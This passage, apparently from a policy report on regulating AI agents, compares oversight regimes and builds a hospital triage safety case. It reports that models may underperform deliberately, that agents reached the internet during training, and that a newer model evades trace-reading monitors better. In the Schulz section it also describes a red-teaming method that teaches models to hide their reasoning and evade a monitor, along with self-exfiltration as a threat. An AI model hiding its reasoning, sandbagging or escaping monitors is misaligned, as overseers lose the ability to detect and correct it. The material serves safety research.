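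The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, included generative and agentic AI in its supervisory toolkit. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, supervisors should consider how complex a system is, whether a person would catch an error before it did harm, and how serious that harm could be. They may also look at a firm's testing, outside suppliers and records. The toolkit gives supervisors questions to ask, which is easier than setting a standard for a new technology.

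| Field | What the maker or user must show | Who checks | What survives an accident | Fixed job and known range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use | FDA; in the UK, approved bodies for higher-risk devices | Patient's record, incident reports, maker's logs | Yes, apart from pre-agreed changes |
| Aviation (EASA's concept paper) | Data and performance that cover the operating range | EASA | Flight data and cockpit voice recordings | Yes |
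| Driverless cars (UN rules) | Safety case and audited safety management | Public authority in the EU; manufacturer in the US | Time-stamped events and sensor data | Yes, though the range can be wide |
| US banks | Sound design and accurate results | Bank's own experts; bank supervisors | Model documents and monitoring reports | Mostly; generative and agentic AI excluded |
| Securities firms (IOSCO toolkit) | Controls in proportion to the risk | National supervisors | Firm's own records | No |

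### Is a reasoning trace like a flight recorder?

An airliner's flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. The UN rules require a similar recorder in driverless cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it logs when the driving system switches on or off, leaves its permitted conditions or falls back to a safer mode, and it stores vehicle movements and sensor data around a collision. In April 2026, the working group proposed a correction that would make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

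Ordinary crash recorders typically store data only if the impact is severe enough to set off the air bags, so they can miss a collision with a pedestrian. TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, from a British transport research company, explains that the new recorder lets regulators compare what the car did with what it should have done. Regulators can make this comparison without knowing how the car made its decisions.

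A reasoning trace differs from an instrument reading because the system under investigation generates it. An altimeter can fail, but it isn't trained to produce readings that earn a reward. A trace is more like a cockpit voice recording, which captures what the crew said, including their mistakes and misunderstandings. Investigators compare the recording with the instrument readings.

In the triage case, the hospital's software could record that one monitored bed was free, that the "very urgent" group was at 19%, that the assistant answered "urgent", and that the nurse accepted this after eight seconds. These facts would lead an investigator to look at the bed limit. Only the trace would show that the assistant's reasoning had reached "very urgent" before it mentioned the limit.

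A regulator that wanted a flight recorder for AI should therefore start with the measurements, and have software outside the model collect them so an agent cannot edit them. The trace would be a valuable addition. Aviation also offers a precedent for confidentiality, since international rules restrict the release of cockpit voice recordings but let accident investigators listen to them.

### Where a general-purpose agent breaks the pattern

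If the hospital turns its assistant into an agent that can also reserve beds, answer relatives' emails and order supplies, the evidence from triage will be of very little use in assessing how it does the new jobs. The Federal Reserve recognises this problem in its guidance on ordinary models, and suggests more analysis and a review of controls before a bank extends a model to a new use. But staff can give a general-purpose agent a new use by typing one sentence, and a review may be due without anyone noticing.

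The number of cases to test also grows quickly with the number of steps a system takes. An agent with ten tools that takes six steps can use them in a million sequences, before counting what it writes at each step. A driverless car also faces endlessly varied situations, but it can only steer, brake, accelerate and signal, and the main harm to look for is a crash.

A car can measure or look up most of the conditions it is permitted to drive in, such as rain or the type of road, and it can fall back to a safer mode when it leaves them. An agent has no sensor to detect when a request is outside what its testers covered. There is also no obvious equivalent of the competent human driver for an agent that does some of the work of a nurse, a clerk and a buyer.

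Approval of a frozen model would go out of date quickly as well. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. They argue that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, assurance about logging, access controls and incident response lasts longer, and assurance about who can stop a release lasts longest. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they support the driving regulators' decision to audit the company as well as the car. Even so, a company with excellent procedures can still release a model with an undetected fault.

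### Narrowing the job

A deployer can restore some of the missing assumptions by restricting what the agent may do. If a bank must use a model before finishing its validation, the Federal Reserve's guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A hospital could let an agent reserve beds but not cancel them, and give it no access to email. The hospital's own software should enforce these limits, because the model might not follow an instruction in the prompt.

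Permissions don't stop an agent from doing harm through an allowed action. For example, "urgent" is a valid priority, so the software will accept it unless a clinical rule prohibits it.

Human approval is the usual answer. IOSCO's toolkit, as Mondaq summarises it, distinguishes four arrangements:

- **Human in control:** the system only advises, and a person decides whether to use the advice.
- **Human in the loop:** the system acts only if a person approves.
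- **Human on the loop:** the system acts unless a person objects.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts without anyone's involvement.

The labels describe who has the power to decide, but not whether that person has the time or, unlike the triage nurse, the information to use it. IOSCO itself warns that overseers may rely too much on AI. Properly checking each case before approval also takes a lot of staff time. At two minutes each, 5,000 cases a month would take about 167 hours, roughly the monthly hours of one full-time nurse.

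A fallback is the plan for when the system stops. A driverless car might pull over, while a triage department would return to nurses working from a paper protocol, which they can only do well if they still practise it. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if an agent has released one bed but not yet reserved the next. The hospital could avoid that by making the agent reserve the new bed first.

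### A safety case for the hospital's agent

The hospital could put these pieces together in a safety case without seeing any traces. Suppose the agent can set priorities and reserve beds by itself. The hospital's main claim might be that patients with heart attacks will get too low a priority no more often than they do when nurses decide. (All the figures here are invented.)

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
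|---|---|---|
| The agent can only set priorities and reserve beds | Testers try forbidden commands, and the software blocks them | Staff may grant more access later |
| A clinical rule stops most dangerous downgrades | Replay of 600 past heart attack cases | The rule misses unusual symptoms |
| A doctor reviews each stopped case in time | Unannounced drills, including at night | Drills may not match the busiest evenings |
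| Nurses can take over at once | The department switches the agent off for one shift a month | Nurses may lose skill between exercises |
| The model in use is the one the hospital tested | Developer's notice of each version | The hospital cannot verify the notice |

In the replay, the agent ranks 24 of the 600 patients too low. The clinical rule stops 18 of these errors, which leaves 6, or 1%. Nurses ranked 15 of the same 600 patients too low, or 2.5%. The true rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.2% for the agent with the rule, and from 1.4% to 4.1% for the nurses. Because these ranges overlap, the hospital should probably test more cases before it lets the agent act alone.

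The replay could also make the agent look better than it is. If the old records include anything written after the patient arrived, such as an ECG result, the agent has an easier task than the nurse did. Someone independent should check where each record was cut off.

Because the traces are hidden, this case does not explain why the agent ranks patients as it does, so the hospital could not use it to show that a patient's sex has no effect on the ranking. That would be a separate claim, with paired tests as its evidence. The case also would not cover the agent's emails or orders for supplies. The hospital would have to keep those functions switched off or write another case for them.

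### When the safety case relies on traces

The model's developer can read the traces and could make a different kind of argument. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, starts from four grounds for calling a system safe. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, other controls may prevent one, there may be evidence that the system would not choose to cause one, or another trusted AI may judge it safe. Developers have mostly relied on inability, which gets harder to argue as models improve.

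Schulz proposes combining inability with control. The developer would show that the model cannot carry out a dangerous act, such as copying itself out of the company's servers, without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch that reasoning. The trace would not have to be fully faithful, as long as the model could not plan such an act without the monitor noticing.

It is difficult to test what a model can do without a reasoning trace. Testers will overestimate this ability if they let the model work through the problem in its answer. They may underestimate it if the model deliberately does badly, or if they don't give it the extra computation that even meaningless filler text can provide.

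For the monitoring half, Schulz recommends a method from Emmons and colleagues, in which testers give the model increasing help to evade the monitor. The testers explain how the monitor works, suggest ways to hide reasoning, give the model private space to plan, search automatically for better prompts, and finally train the model against the monitor. With enough of this training, the model evaded the monitor completely. The developer would therefore have to argue that ordinary training had put much less pressure on the model to hide its reasoning than this training did, and Schulz says there is no rigorous way to compare the two pressures.

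Schulz would treat the safety case for a widely used model as failed if any prompt enabled the model to evade the monitor, because the model may come across instructions for doing so in published papers. This standard is strict but sensible, since the developer cannot control everything the model reads.

GPT-6 Astra, released almost a year after the roadmap, makes both halves of the argument harder to defend. It can do more without a trace than its predecessor could, and it is better at evading a monitor that reads only the trace. The argument may still work for long, complicated acts, but not for triage, where a model can choose "urgent" without writing out any reasoning.

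In September 2026, OpenAI stated that safety cases should come before frontier training runs continue. Approval before sale would come too late for some risks, as OpenAI's agents had reached the internet during training and testing. The UN driving rules also cover development, through the audited safety management system, but a partly trained driving system in a simulator is much less likely to harm outsiders than an agent with tools.

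A safety case written before each stage of training would have to predict what the model will be able to do by the end of that stage, so it should include a point at which training stops for new tests. If the developer alone judges the case, it decides whether to delay its own product. To match European vehicle approval, an outside authority would have to read the case and be able to refuse approval.

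### Watching the system after approval

All of these regimes depend on noticing problems in use, which is a weak point for AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that NIST held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. It concludes that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are "nascent". The report collects difficulties that practitioners and researchers described, and does not test any monitoring method.

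Practitioners told NIST that they lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure. The gaps listed in the report include poor visibility into models' reasoning and missing information about their data and components. Sharing more can be difficult because activity logs can contain personal data and companies may have promised their customers privacy. Rao and colleagues also found that monitoring depends heavily on how a system is used. That favours sector regulators, since a health regulator, for example, can identify the harm to count more easily than a general AI regulator can.

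One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring detected an anomaly. The hospital can address this in its safety case by stating how many missed heart attacks in a month would lead it to switch the agent off. If it sees 50 heart attacks a month and the agent's true miss rate is 1%, three or more misses would occur in only about 1.4% of months, so three would be a reasonable limit. But if an update raised the miss rate to 6%, there would still be about a 42% chance of fewer than three misses in the first month. The hospital should therefore rerun the 600 old cases after every update, before the agent sees another patient.
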